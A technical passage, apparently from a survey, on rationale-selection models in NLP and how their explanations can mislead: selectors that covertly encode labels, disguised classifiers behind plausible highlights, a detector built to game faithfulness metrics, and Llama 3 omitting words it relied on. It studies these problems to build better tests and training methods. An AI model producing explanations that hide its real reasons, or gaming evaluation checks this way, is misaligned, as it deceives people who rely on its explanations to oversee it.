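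The other main failure case, the dominant selector, is harder to notice because the highlighted words look reasonable. In an invented example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned that "Iran" predicts a negative label, but it has also learned from human-marked rationales that people don't select such words. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" and passes "disappointed" to the predictor. A reader would think the model had made an understandable mistake about "disappointed", when its bias against Iran caused the error.

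This selector had an incentive to leave out "Iran" because it was imitating people. An unsupervised selector has no such incentive and could select "Iran", but it can still reduce a review to a single convenient word. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a long, mixed review of a book holder in which the selector keeps only "nice". That highlight doesn't show whether the product's sturdiness affected the decision, because the selector may have taken sturdiness into account before it chose "nice".

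One proposal is to reverse the order of selection and prediction. The predictor first classifies the full text, and the selector then looks for words that are enough for the same predictor to reach the same label. The highlight is then presented as evidence for a decision already made. However, words outside the highlight may have influenced that decision, which RNP was meant to rule out.

### A hidden classifier

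Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, turn the same worry into a construction:

1. Train an ordinary, opaque classifier on the full text.
2. Build a selector that keeps the first word if this classifier predicts "positive", and the first two words if it predicts "negative".
3. Train a predictor to recover the classifier's decision from the selected words.

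The result is as accurate as the opaque classifier and no easier to understand. It is also easy to disguise. In step 2, the selector could instead keep the three most positive words when the classifier predicts "positive" and the three most negative when it predicts "negative". A single network could then learn to imitate the classifier and selector together. To a reader, the selector would seem to pick sensible words, and the predictor would seem to draw the obvious conclusion from them.

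Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a prediction only if people also understand why the selector chose it. This is a demanding standard, and the construction shows that such a model is possible, but not that training produces one. They therefore also trained RNP and HardKuma on short film reviews with five possible ratings. To test how the selectors behave when a word changes but the meaning doesn't, they replaced single words with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Human raters checked 100 such changes and judged that 91 left the sentiment the same.

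Even when the prediction stayed the same, the selection changed in 22.6% of cases for RNP and 33.5% for HardKuma. The RNP result is not very worrying because 78.3% of its changes involved the replaced word itself, and a selector may reasonably treat a new word differently. With HardKuma, more than 70% of the changes affected other words, often five or more words away. Still, most of the altered selections differed by only one word.

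In a small user study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten of a model's selections, then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, and guessing would give about 40. But predicting how a synonym will change a model's selection is hard, and someone could fail at it and still have a useful general idea of what the model selects.

### Accuracy and agreement with people

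A predictor can be accurate even when the rationale is poor. In the hotel results that Liu and colleagues report, RNP classified service correctly in 97.5% of reviews, but its rationale F1 was only 33.5. RNP selected 11.0% of the text, close to the 11.5% in the gold rationales, so the length of the selection doesn't explain the low F1. Its precision of 34.2% was about three times what random selection would give, so it did find some of the right words. Accuracy was also much higher than rationale F1 for location (97.5% and 47.1) and cleanliness (96.0% and 31.6).

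DeYoung and colleagues found a more extreme case on MultiRC, the dataset of questions about passages. A version of RNP trained on gold rationales scored 65.5 for labels and 45.6 for rationale F1. The unsupervised version did nearly as well on labels, at 64.8, but its training had degenerated and its rationale F1 was 0.

But a low F1 doesn't prove that a selection is bad. Annotators mark what persuades them, and they may stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. Suppose a hotel guest complains about a rude receptionist and a forty-minute wait, and the annotator marks only the receptionist. A selector that picks the wait gets an F1 of 0, even though the wait is also a good reason for the label. To address this problem, DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete markings for part of their test data.

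People also disagree with each other. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, individual annotators matched the majority marking with an F1 of 62, compared with 87 for the claims in FEVER. The BoolQ figure is probably too high, because each annotator's own marks counted towards the majority.

A high F1 also doesn't prove that the selected words are the real evidence for the decision. Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector would score well, and so would the one that hides "Iran" behind "disappointed". Jacovi and Goldberg object to training for plausibility for this reason. A user wants to understand the model's decision even when it is wrong, but training for plausibility rewards the model for justifying whatever it decided.

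### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and retraining

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores that measure faithfulness without gold rationales. Let m(x) be the probability a model gives its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the rationale.

- Sufficiency is m(x) − m(r), the drop in probability when the model receives only the rationale. A low value is good.
- Comprehensiveness is m(x) − m(x without r), the drop when the model receives everything except the rationale. A high value is good.

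For example, suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 from the full review, 0.85 from the rationale alone and 0.40 from the rest of the review. Sufficiency is then 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.50, both good results.

DeYoung and colleagues used these scores only for models that read the full text, because they regarded RNP as faithful by construction. We would learn little about RNP from the scores anyway. If its predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", it will be confident when it receives the full stop and probably less confident without it, so both scores will look good. A predictor that relies on a planted comma would do equally well. A good score shows that the words affected the output, which can be true in either failure.

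The scores also depend on how a model reacts to fragments unlike the texts it was built to classify. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by adding a detector that identifies whether an input is a full text, a rationale or the remainder. The model then behaves normally on full texts, but its predictions are near-certain on rationales and have almost no confidence on remainders. For rationales taken from attention weights on film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the label score or the rationales. With the detector, randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than LIME's 0.38 without it. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce such a detector, but the result shows that these scores are weak evidence of how a model handles real reviews.

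The ROAR method (short for "remove and retrain") trains a new model on the fragments so that they are no longer unfamiliar. But Jethani and colleagues point out that the new model can learn the selector's code. If the selector keeps full stops only in positive reviews, the new training set has positive reviews reduced to a full stop and negative reviews without one, and any classifier can learn that rule. Retraining doesn't prevent this because it replaces only the predictor, while the information about the label comes from the selector.

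### An evaluator that has never met the selector

Jethani and colleagues' alternative, EVAL-X, keeps the evaluator away from the selector during training:

1. For each training example, keep or drop every feature with a probability of 0.5, regardless of its value.
2. Train the evaluator to predict the label from what remains.
3. Give the trained evaluator the selector's rationales and measure its accuracy.

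Because the masks in step 1 are random, they carry no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn to predict the label from the visible values alone. With enough data and a powerful enough network, it learns the true probability of each label given any subset of features. If the selector and predictor together are much more accurate than the evaluator on the same rationales, the selector has probably been passing on extra information.

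EVAL-X is the separate predictor that recognised only 11.4% of the handwritten digits from L2X's single pixels. INVASE's score also fell, though not as far:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |

The INVASE result is harder to interpret than L2X's. Its selections barely varied between digits, so they could encode little about the label. But its predictor could specialise in those pixels, while the evaluator had to handle every possible mask, so some of the drop may be the evaluator's own error.

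This problem could be worse for text. A random mask keeps about 72 words of a 145-word beer review and almost never as few as 14, so an evaluator trained this way gets almost no training on short rationales. In a check by Jethani and colleagues, however, EVAL-X's scores were similar to those of separate models trained for individual subsets.

When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists independently ranked the selections of four methods on 50 images. L2X ranked last, with an average rank of 3.57, and REAL-X, which trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X, ranked best. Both the EVAL-X result and the radiologists' rankings indicate that L2X's selections were poor evidence.

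EVAL-X is much less sensitive when a selector leaves out a single important feature. L2X often omitted the switch feature on the three artificial datasets. Its own accuracy there was 67.1%, 70.5% and 76.7%, and its accuracy under EVAL-X was 68.4%, 70.1% and 76.9%, so comparing the accuracies did not reveal the omission.

Hsia and colleagues also showed that a selector can decide the label first and still pass this test. Their selector took the label from a full-text classifier, then picked the review's words most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words per film review, the pair was 92.5% accurate and EVAL-X 83.7%, a drop below their 10% threshold for a warning. They regard this as a failure of the test. But words such as "terrible" do carry information about the label, so they should score well on EVAL-X, which measures how informative the words are. This means a dominant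 selector will pass if it chooses informative words.

### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues give a formal definition of what the selector adds. Let v be the set of positions that the selector keeps in some text, xᵥ the words at those positions, and Y the label. The selector is encoding if, for selections that occur with more than zero probability,

P(Y | xᵥ, the selector chose v) ≠ P(Y | xᵥ)

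The selector's choice of words carries information about the label that the words themselves don't. Suppose a selector reports a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither fact helps a doctor, but the selector's choice between them reveals the diagnosis.

The lone full stop also fits the definition, since it predicts a positive label only because the selector tends to pick full stops from positive reviews. The definition is more lenient than Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition because it allows the selection to depend on dropped words, as long as that dependence adds no information about the label.

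It also explains why EVAL-X does not detect when a rationale omits a switch, meaning a feature that determines which other feature predicts the label. Puli and colleagues use three features, A, B and C, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals A with probability 0.9 when C is 1, and equals B with the same probability when C is 0. An encoding selector keeps A when C is 1 and B when C is 0, but never keeps C.

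Given only A, the evaluator assigns a 70% probability to the label matching it, because A is decisive in half of all cases and irrelevant in the other half. But the selector selects A only when it is decisive, so the label matches it 90% of the time. The evaluator is as accurate as the pair's own predictor but less confident, so only a score based on probabilities reveals a difference.

The table compares four selectors by the average natural log of the probability the evaluator gives the correct label, where higher is better. The last column shows STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues developed from EVAL-X. STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty of α times the information that the choice of positions adds about the label, and they set α to 20. The values are calculated from the probabilities above.

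| What the selector keeps | Encoding? | EVAL-X score | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and whichever of A and B is decisive | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of A and B is decisive | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always A | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always C | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X always gives its best score to a selector that doesn't encode. But if a length limit allows only one feature, EVAL-X gives the encoding selector the highest score. STRIPE-X ranks that selector last, and with a large enough α, STRIPE-X ranks every encoding selector below every non-encoding one.

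Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to the 2024 language model Llama 3. They gave it short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, followed by a second sentence that was either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked it to name the sentiment and select all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which was needed to tell which adjective applied to the film. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the −0.69 that marks an encoding selector in this task.

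They computed that score from the five most common selections. This would be difficult with long reviews, because estimating how much information each selection adds about the label would require many examples of the same selection, and nearly every review can have its own set of selected positions.

### Dataset shortcuts pass these tests

Neither EVAL-X nor STRIPE-X exposes a dataset shortcut. In the IMDB experiment with planted punctuation, the mark at the start of each training review matched the label 80% of the time. An evaluator trained on randomly masked versions of these reviews would learn the same correlation. If a selector then kept only the first token of every review, the evaluator, like the jointly trained predictor, would be right about 80% of the time on similar reviews. The selector also wouldn't be encoding the label in its choice of token, because it always chooses the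 same position, which adds no information about the label beyond the mark itself.

| Test | Can it detect a selector-made cue? | Can it detect a dataset shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar data | No | No |
| Rationale F1 | Only if the cue consists of words that people wouldn't mark | Only if the shortcut consists of words that people wouldn't mark |
| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | No | No |
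| Retraining on the rationale | No | No |
| Predicting the decision from the mask alone | Sometimes, if the cue is position or length | No |
| EVAL-X | Yes, if the selected words are weak evidence by themselves | No |
| STRIPE-X | Yes, if there are enough data to estimate it | No |

Detecting a shortcut requires something from outside the original data. *UNMASK* uses a language model to reword texts, removing a suspected cue while keeping the meaning. It then measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence may imply or contradict the other, this test confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten suspected cues and RoBERTa, a similar network, on six. So a cue can correlate with the label in the data without a particular model using it.

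If rationale F1 and EVAL-X accuracy are both low, the selector is probably signalling the label, provided that the evaluator can handle short rationales. If F1 is low but EVAL-X accuracy is high, the selected words predict the label in this dataset. They could be a shortcut or a valid reason that the annotators didn't mark, like the forty-minute wait at the hotel.

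## Which changes to training stop the selector from signalling the label?

The selector can signal the label only if its choices depend on the label and the predictor has learned to infer the label from those choices. Most remedies change how the predictor is trained, because a signal has no benefit if the predictor doesn't use it. The oldest remedy instead penalises the selector for evidence it leaves out of the rationale.

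### Penalising what the selector leaves out

If the selector keeps only a full stop, the real evidence stays among the dropped words, and another model could infer the label from them. The three-player method in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this to detect a code during training. Its extra model, the complement predictor, tries to predict the label from the dropped words alone. Let Lₚ be the ordinary predictor's cross-entropy on the rationale and L꜀ the complement predictor's cross-entropy on the rest. Each predictor minimises its own loss, while the selector minimises

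Lₚ + λ × max(0, Lₚ − L꜀ + h) + penalties for length and broken-up selections

The margin h sets how much higher the complement predictor's loss must be than the ordinary predictor's. Suppose h is 0.3 and the selector signals the label with full stops, so that both predictors have a loss of 0.1. The middle term is then 0.3λ. If the selector moves the real evidence into the rationale, the complement predictor's loss L꜀ rises to about 0.69, the loss of a coin flip, and the term drops to zero. The term also penalizes codes based on position, because the complement predictor receives zeros where the selector kept words and can use the same pattern.

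The paper proves that a selection minimises this loss if it meets three conditions: it predicts the label as well as the full text does, it leaves the dropped words less informative by at least h, and it stays within the length limits. Each condition brings one term of the loss to its lowest value. The proof assumes that such a selection exists and that both predictors are as good as possible. The theorem shows only that the selected words predict the label and that the dropped words predict it less well, not that the selected words are reasons for the label.

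The complement predictor helped most where signalling was easiest, which was when the selector received a predicted label in advance. In that setting, precision on beer reviews had fallen to 68.4%. Adding the complement predictor raised it to 85.7%, while accuracy fell only from 87.1% to 86.2%. For ordinary RNP, precision barely changed with 10% of the words selected, but recall with 20% selected rose from 80.0% to 85.2%. When human readers saw only the words that a selector had dropped, they guessed the sentiment correctly in 58.0% of cases for the three-player model with the predicted label and 63.5% for RNP, so both selectors had dropped some of the evidence.

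The complement predictor adds a third network during training and makes the problem with dataset shortcuts worse. In the artificial dataset with one cause and two shortcuts, if the selector keeps only the cause X₁, Lₚ can fall to 0.47 bits, but the complement predictor has both shortcuts and can reach 0.39. The correct selection is therefore penalized for any positive h. Adding the shortcut X₂ to the selection lowers Lₚ to 0.26 and raises L꜀ to 0.47, which removes the penalty for any h up to 0.21.

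*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives a possible real case. The task was to name the relation between "software" and "company" in a sentence about someone who worked for a software company to pay off college loans. The three-player model selected "loans", which has nothing to do with the relation. The researchers suspect a bias in the dataset and acknowledge that their model will select irrelevant words if those words correlate with the label.

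### Keeping the predictor away from the selector

Jethani and colleagues prevent the predictor from learning a code by never training it on the selector's choices. Each training step of their method, REAL-X, has two parts:

1. Keep or drop every feature at random, with equal probability, and train the predictor on what remains.
2. Apply the selector's mask, measure the predictor's loss on the result, and update only the selector, with a price of λ for each feature kept.

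As with EVAL-X, the random masks carry no information about the label. Training the predictor first and the selector afterwards gave similar results.

On the handwritten digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate with its own predictor and 86.7% accurate under EVAL-X, where L2X had dropped to 11.4%. Jethani and colleagues also built a control, BASE-X, which uses the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains the predictor jointly with the selector. Its accuracy dropped from 92.8% to 56.9% under EVAL-X, so most of REAL-X's advantage comes from training the predictor separately.

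EVAL-X is trained in the same way as REAL-X's predictor, so testing with it favours REAL-X. The radiologists' judgement of the chest X-rays is better evidence. They gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 among the four methods, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The remaining drop on digits, from 93.8% to 86.7%, may mean that the selector learned to exploit errors specific to its own predictor, which random masks don't prevent.

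REAL-X also selected the switch feature in every example of the three artificial datasets, whereas L2X and INVASE often left it out. This result depends on λ, the penalty per selected feature. In the example by Puli and colleagues, where C determines whether A or B matters, including C improves the average log-probability by a little over 0.11. If λ is higher than that, dropping C improves REAL-X's objective too.

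The tradeoff is that REAL-X selects more irrelevant features, which made up 2.6% to 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.1% to 3.1% for INVASE. The experiments covered only tables and images, and long texts would probably need sparser masks. REAL-X also does not protect against dataset shortcuts, because its predictor learns them just as EVAL-X does.

FRESH, the method in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, separates the models completely:

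1. Train a classifier on full texts and score each word's importance by its attention weight or gradient.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken span, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the selected words alone.

The final classifier has no influence on the selection, so training never rewards the selector for encoding the label in its selection. Training was also much more stable with FRESH than with RNP. Across five random starting points (seeds) on short film reviews, RNP's label scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, while those of FRESH's best version stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The next table shows average label scores (F1 averaged over the classes) for the best version of each method.

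| Data | Share of text kept | Full text | RNP | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Clinical trial reports | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

These scores measure prediction, and they would also rise if the selector signalled the label to the predictor through a code. The paper's test with human readers is better evidence about the rationales. People who saw only one unbroken span from a long film review named the right label 92% of the time when FRESH chose the span, 88% when RNP chose it, and 84% when it was a random span of the same length. Because random spans score so high, the test can't separate good selectors by much.

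The label can still leak into FRESH's selections by accident. If the first classifier gives high scores to different kinds of words in positive and negative reviews, the final classifier can learn that pattern, because it trains on the finished selections. Unlike in RNP, no feedback strengthens the pattern. The researchers acknowledge that FRESH doesn't readily show why it selected a given rationale. FRESH needs two rounds of training, one for each classifier, but avoids RNP's long search for good penalty weights. It also doesn't filter out dataset shortcuts, because a classifier trained on full texts will tend to give a high score to any word that predicts the label.

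### Tying the predictor to the full text

*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the selector and the predictor a shared encoder, the part of the network that turns words into numerical representations. The two differ only in their last layer, which scores words for selection in the selector and outputs the label in the predictor. Because the shared encoder also has to process full reviews, the predictor should be less likely to learn to treat a hyphen as a sign of a negative review. In one negative aroma review, RNP selected only a hyphen and still predicted the right label, while FR selected a passage that begins "stale cereal grains dominate".

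Liu and colleagues offer a proof that this design rules out codes. They call a token uninformative if adding it to any part of the text does not change the label probabilities. By their theorem, FR's predictor at the optimum gives the same output for every rationale containing only such tokens. If the theorem holds, the selector could not use a full stop to signal one label and a comma to signal another.

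The proof has two gaps. It assumes that an extra token that leaves the prediction unchanged also leaves the selection of the other words unchanged, but two different selections can lead to the same prediction. It then infers that the encoder's representation of each word is unchanged too, but the last layer reduces about 200 numbers to one score, so many different representations can give the same score. The theorem is therefore best read as an explanation of why sharing might help.

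A different approach starts from an odd result in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Liu and colleagues gave full hotel reviews to RNP predictors trained only on rationales. For service, accuracy was 96.5% on rationales but 50.0% on full reviews. For cleanliness, it was 95.5% and 50.5%, and the predictor labelled every full review negative. They call this "rationale shift", meaning that the predictor has learned to rely on something in the rationales that doesn't match the meaning of the text.

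The unfamiliar length of the full reviews could explain part of the drop, but length alone can't explain a result no better than guessing. The predictors produced by DAR, the proposed remedy, were also trained only on rationales, and they were between 89.0% and 98.0% accurate on full texts.

DAR first trains a classifier on full texts and freezes it. The selector then minimises the sum of two prediction losses on the same rationale, one from the ordinary predictor and one from the frozen classifier. The ordinary predictor may learn to predict the label from a lone full stop, but the frozen classifier has not adapted to the selector, so it should predict poorly from the same input. However, its output for any short rationale may be unreliable because it was trained only on full texts.

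Hu and Yu (2024), in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, guide the selector as well as the predictor. Their method, G-RAT, adds a guidance module that processes the full text, gives each word a weight and predicts the label. Random noise in the weights is meant to stop them from carrying a code of their own. Training uses the module in two ways:

- The selector learns to match the weights. Each target is the word's weight divided by the average weight, capped at 1. In a four-word text with weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the targets are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2.
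- The predictor learns to match the module's prediction, so that the rationale leads to the same output as the full text.

The first kind of guidance dominates early in training, and the second gradually replaces it. Removing the word weights lowered F1 for aroma from 76.6 to 65.3, and removing the matched predictions lowered it to 69.2.

The table compares rationale F1 on decorrelated beer reviews and on hotel reviews, with selections about as long as the gold rationales.

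| Method | Beer, appearance | Beer, aroma | Beer, palate | Hotel, location | Hotel, service | Hotel, cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| FR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |
| DAR | 79.8 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 56.0 | 48.4 | 39.5 |
| G-RAT | 84.0 | 76.6 | 65.2 | 57.6 | 46.3 | 39.2 |

All three methods beat RNP by a wide margin, except on palate. However, lowering the predictor's learning rate, a one-line fix for interlocking, scored slightly higher than all of them on the same three beer aspects, and it does nothing to stop the selector from signalling the label. Much of the improvement in the table may therefore come from better coordination between the two models early in training, which F1 on ordinary data can't distinguish from resistance to signalling.

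A more direct test starts the selector off with a code. Liu and colleagues trained a palate selector to keep the first token of positive reviews and drop it from negative ones, then began normal joint training. When the initial code was about 71% accurate, RNP ended with an F1 of 10.8 and FR with 58.1. Hu and Yu made the test harder by keeping the usual penalties on length and broken-up selections while the selector learned the code. These are their F1 scores for palate:

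| Approximate accuracy of the initial code | RNP | FR | G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 61.5 |
| 65% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 59.6 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50.4 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

FR failed even with a code that was right only 60% of the time, which we wouldn't expect from the theorem. G-RAT withstood much more accurate codes but failed completely at 75%. With the 60% code, RNP's selector and predictor reached 85.9% accuracy while selecting almost no words about palate, so joint training had apparently turned a weak code into a strong one. They may also have found other cues near the start of the review, where most reviewers describe appearance. Ordinary training doesn't begin with a planted code, so the test measures how well a method recovers from signalling, not how often signalling arises.

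FR needs the least compute of these methods because it removes an encoder, though Liu and colleagues warn that it may be hard to combine with methods that use extra modules. DAR and G-RAT each need a third network during training, and G-RAT has two more loss weights to set. None of the three addresses dataset shortcuts. If praise for a beer's taste predicts its aroma rating, a model trained on full texts will learn that correlation, and DAR's frozen classifier or G-RAT's guidance module will steer the selector towards the praise for taste.

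### Adding noise to the rationale

Another way to disrupt the selector's signalling is to add noise to the selected words during training, as *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) does. Suppose the selector includes a full stop in every positive rationale and in no negative one. If the classes are balanced and noise removes the full stop from 10% of positive rationales and inserts one in 10% of negative ones, the full stop's information about the label falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. Real evidence spread over several words should lose less information, because some of the words usually survive.

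In the paper, adding noise to a BERT-based version of A2R, the method with a second, soft-attention predictor, raised rationale F1 on all four datasets, by up to 21% in relative terms. The evidence for this improvement was strong for MultiRC and a new set of film reviews (p < 0.01), weaker for FEVER (p < 0.05) and weak for the ERASER film reviews (p < 0.1).

The benefit doesn't carry over reliably to other settings. When Liu and colleagues added noise to RNP and selected about 10% of each beer review, F1 rose from 48.8 to 56.2 for appearance but fell from 58.7 to 46.2 for palate. Palate F1 also fell when they selected 20% or 30%. Perhaps this is because palate rationales are the shortest of the three aspects, so each lost word matters more.

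Adding noise requires no extra network, only a setting for how much to add. Its effect on a dataset shortcut depends on the shortcut's form. Noise would make a single planted comma less reliable, but a whole sentence about the taste would withstand it roughly as well as one about the smell.

### Finding the code and untraining it

The extra selector that Liu and colleagues used to attack RNP's predictor can also help repair it. In their method, A2I, this attacker looks for words that make the predictor output the wrong label, and the predictor then learns to treat those words as uninformative. Let Y be 1 for a positive review X and 0 for a negative one, and let g(X) and a(X) be the words that the selector and the attacker pick. CE stands for cross-entropy and f for the predictor. Training alternates between two steps:

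- The attacker minimises CE(1 − Y, f(a(X))), the loss measured against the wrong label.
- The selector and predictor minimise CE(Y, f(g(X))), as in RNP. The predictor also minimises CE(½, f(a(X))), which is lowest when it gives each label a probability of 50% for the attacker's words.

All reviews contain full stops. Suppose the selector picks a single full stop as the rationale for every positive review but never for a negative one, and the predictor has learned to assign a 95% probability to "positive" when it receives a full stop.

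1. The attacker picks a full stop from a negative review. The predictor outputs 95% positive, so the attack succeeds, and the attacker's loss is only −ln 0.95 = 0.05.
2. The predictor's additional loss on this full stop is −½ ln 0.95 − ½ ln 0.05 = 1.52. The minimum is 0.69, at 50%, so training pushes the output down.
3. The selector's full stops from positive reviews push it back up. With equal numbers from both sources, the output settles at 75%.
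4. A full stop now costs the selector −ln 0.75 = 0.29 per positive review. Take a real reason that is present in every positive review but only a fifth of the negative ones. Its output settles at about 92%, for a loss of 0.09, so the selector does better by switching to it.
5. After the switch, full stops come only from the attacker, and the output for them falls to 50%.

The 75% follows from a formula that Liu and colleagues derive to show that the method doesn't destroy real reasons when a negative review also contains some praise. If a piece of evidence occurs in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones, the predictor's output for it settles at 1 − P₂ ÷ (2P₁ + 2P₂), which is at least 75% when P₁ is at least as large as P₂. The formula also holds for full stops, so the extra loss by itself only weakens a code. The selector still has to find something better, and interlocking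 could prevent that.

After this treatment, attacks on the beer models succeeded only about 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that the predictor no longer relies on trivial patterns. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the predictor was trained against this same attacker with 50% as the target. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the finished predictor, would be a harder test.

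The F1 scores provide separate evidence. Here the selections cover about 10% of the text.

| Method | Beer, appearance | Beer, aroma | Beer, palate | Hotel, location | Hotel, service | Hotel, cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| RNP with noise | 56.2 | 59.8 | 46.2 | 49.2 | 44.0 | 37.2 |
| RNP with attacker | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
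| FR | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |
| FR with attacker | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 |

The attacker raised RNP's F1 in all six columns, and in six more comparisons with longer selections from the beer reviews. The largest gains were on hotel service, from 33.5 to 47.1, and beer appearance, from 48.8 to 57.8. FR gained less on hotels, where it was already stronger.

All the text experiments used a single random seed, and Liu and colleagues copied the hotel scores for RNP and FR from the earlier FR paper. They argue that so many comparisons in the same direction can't be an accident. This is a fair argument that there is some improvement, but it doesn't establish the size of any one gain. Two papers that ran RNP on the aroma reviews, with selections of similar length, reported F1 scores of 58.1 and 64.9, so differences of a few points could easily come from the seed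 or the tuning. On two sets of artificial graphs, where they averaged over five seeds, the gains were 3.6 and 1.4 points, each smaller than the standard deviation of RNP's scores.

The attacker, a third network added during training, might also weaken some dataset shortcuts. Liu and colleagues describe a review that praises a beer's appearance but criticises its taste. The attacker would pick the criticism, and the predictor would learn that comments on taste don't decide the appearance rating. This works only if the data contain enough such reviews. The beer datasets do, because Lei and colleagues had already removed most of the correlation between aspects, but this also means the experiments don't test the method on strong shortcuts.

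The attacker would have little effect on the commas planted in the film reviews. A comma opens 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. If the selector always keeps the first token, ordinary training teaches the predictor to give a comma an 80% probability of "positive". The attacker can use only the few negative reviews that start with a comma, so by the same calculation as for the full stop, it would lower that probability only to 75%.

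## Can comparing or altering the data expose dataset shortcuts?

Within one dataset, a planted comma can predict the label as well as a real reason does. A second dataset may help distinguish them, because the comma might match the label in 90% of reviews in one collection and 70% in another, while the real reason is equally reliable in both. *Invariant Rationalization* uses this comparison to train the model. It calls each subset of the data an environment, and assumes that the inputs vary between environments while the true cause relates to the label in the same way in all of them.

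### A second environment

The artificial dataset with one cause and two shortcuts, each right 90% of the time, serves as the first environment. The second environment differs in one respect: X₁ is 1 in 60% of the texts instead of 50%. The label still copies X₁ with probability 0.9, so the cause is as reliable as before. For X₂, an effect of the label, the probabilities change:

1. Y is 1 in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of texts.
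2. X₂ and Y are both 1 in 0.9 × 0.58 = 52.2% of texts, and X₂ is 1 while Y is 0 in 0.1 × 0.42 = 4.2%.
3. When X₂ is 1, Y is therefore 1 with probability 0.522 ÷ 0.564 = 0.926.
4. When X₂ is 0, the same calculation gives Y = 0 with probability 0.378 ÷ 0.436 = 0.867.

For X₃, the two probabilities become 0.912 and 0.883. All four were 0.9 in the first environment. The method therefore adds a constraint to the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion:

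maximise I(Y;Z) subject to Y ⊥ E | Z

The constraint requires the label Y to be independent of the environment E once the rationale Z is known. X₁ satisfies it, while X₂ and X₃ on their own do not.

However, even with this change in X₁, a selector with room for two features would still select the shortcut along with the cause. Given both X₁ and X₂, the label has the same probabilities in both environments, and the two features together carry more information about the label than X₁ alone. Excluding the shortcut requires the link between X₂ and the label to differ between environments, as it did for the planted punctuation.

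### Two predictors, one with the environment label

Training involves three networks:

- The selector picks the rationale Z.
- The ordinary predictor receives Z alone and minimises its cross-entropy, Lᵢ.
- The environment-aware predictor receives Z and the environment label E, and minimises its own cross-entropy, Lₑ.

Subject to the length limit, the selector minimises Lᵢ + λ h(Lᵢ − Lₑ), where h increases with the gap between the losses, for example h(t) = max(0, t). If both predictors are as good as possible, Lᵢ equals H(Y|Z) and Lₑ equals H(Y|Z,E), so the gap is zero exactly when the constraint holds. After training, only the selector and the ordinary predictor are used, so new texts need no environment label.

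Suppose the selector keeps only the planted punctuation mark, which matches the label in 90% of one half of the film reviews and 70% of the other. The ordinary predictor can reach a loss of 0.72 bits. The environment-aware predictor can rely on the mark more in the first half and reach 0.68, a gap of about 0.05 bits. For X₂ in the artificial dataset, with equal numbers of texts from each environment, the gap is only 0.0017 bits. In theory, a small change in the inputs is enough to expose a shortcut, but the errors of real predictors could easily hide a gap of that size.

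*Invariant Rationalization* also proves that X₁ gives the lowest loss in the worst possible new environment. An adversary can make X₂ and X₃ misleading there, but the theorem assumes that the link between X₁ and the label stays the same. It also assumes unlimited data, sufficiently powerful predictors and perfect training.

### What the comparison achieves

On the film reviews, the method never selected the planted mark, and its accuracy was almost the same whether the mark was uninformative (86.65% on the validation reviews) or misleading (87.05% on the test reviews).

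The results on the strongly correlated beer reviews were less uniform. The table shows rationale F1 for the invariance method and for the better of the two methods compared with it, RNP and the three-player method.

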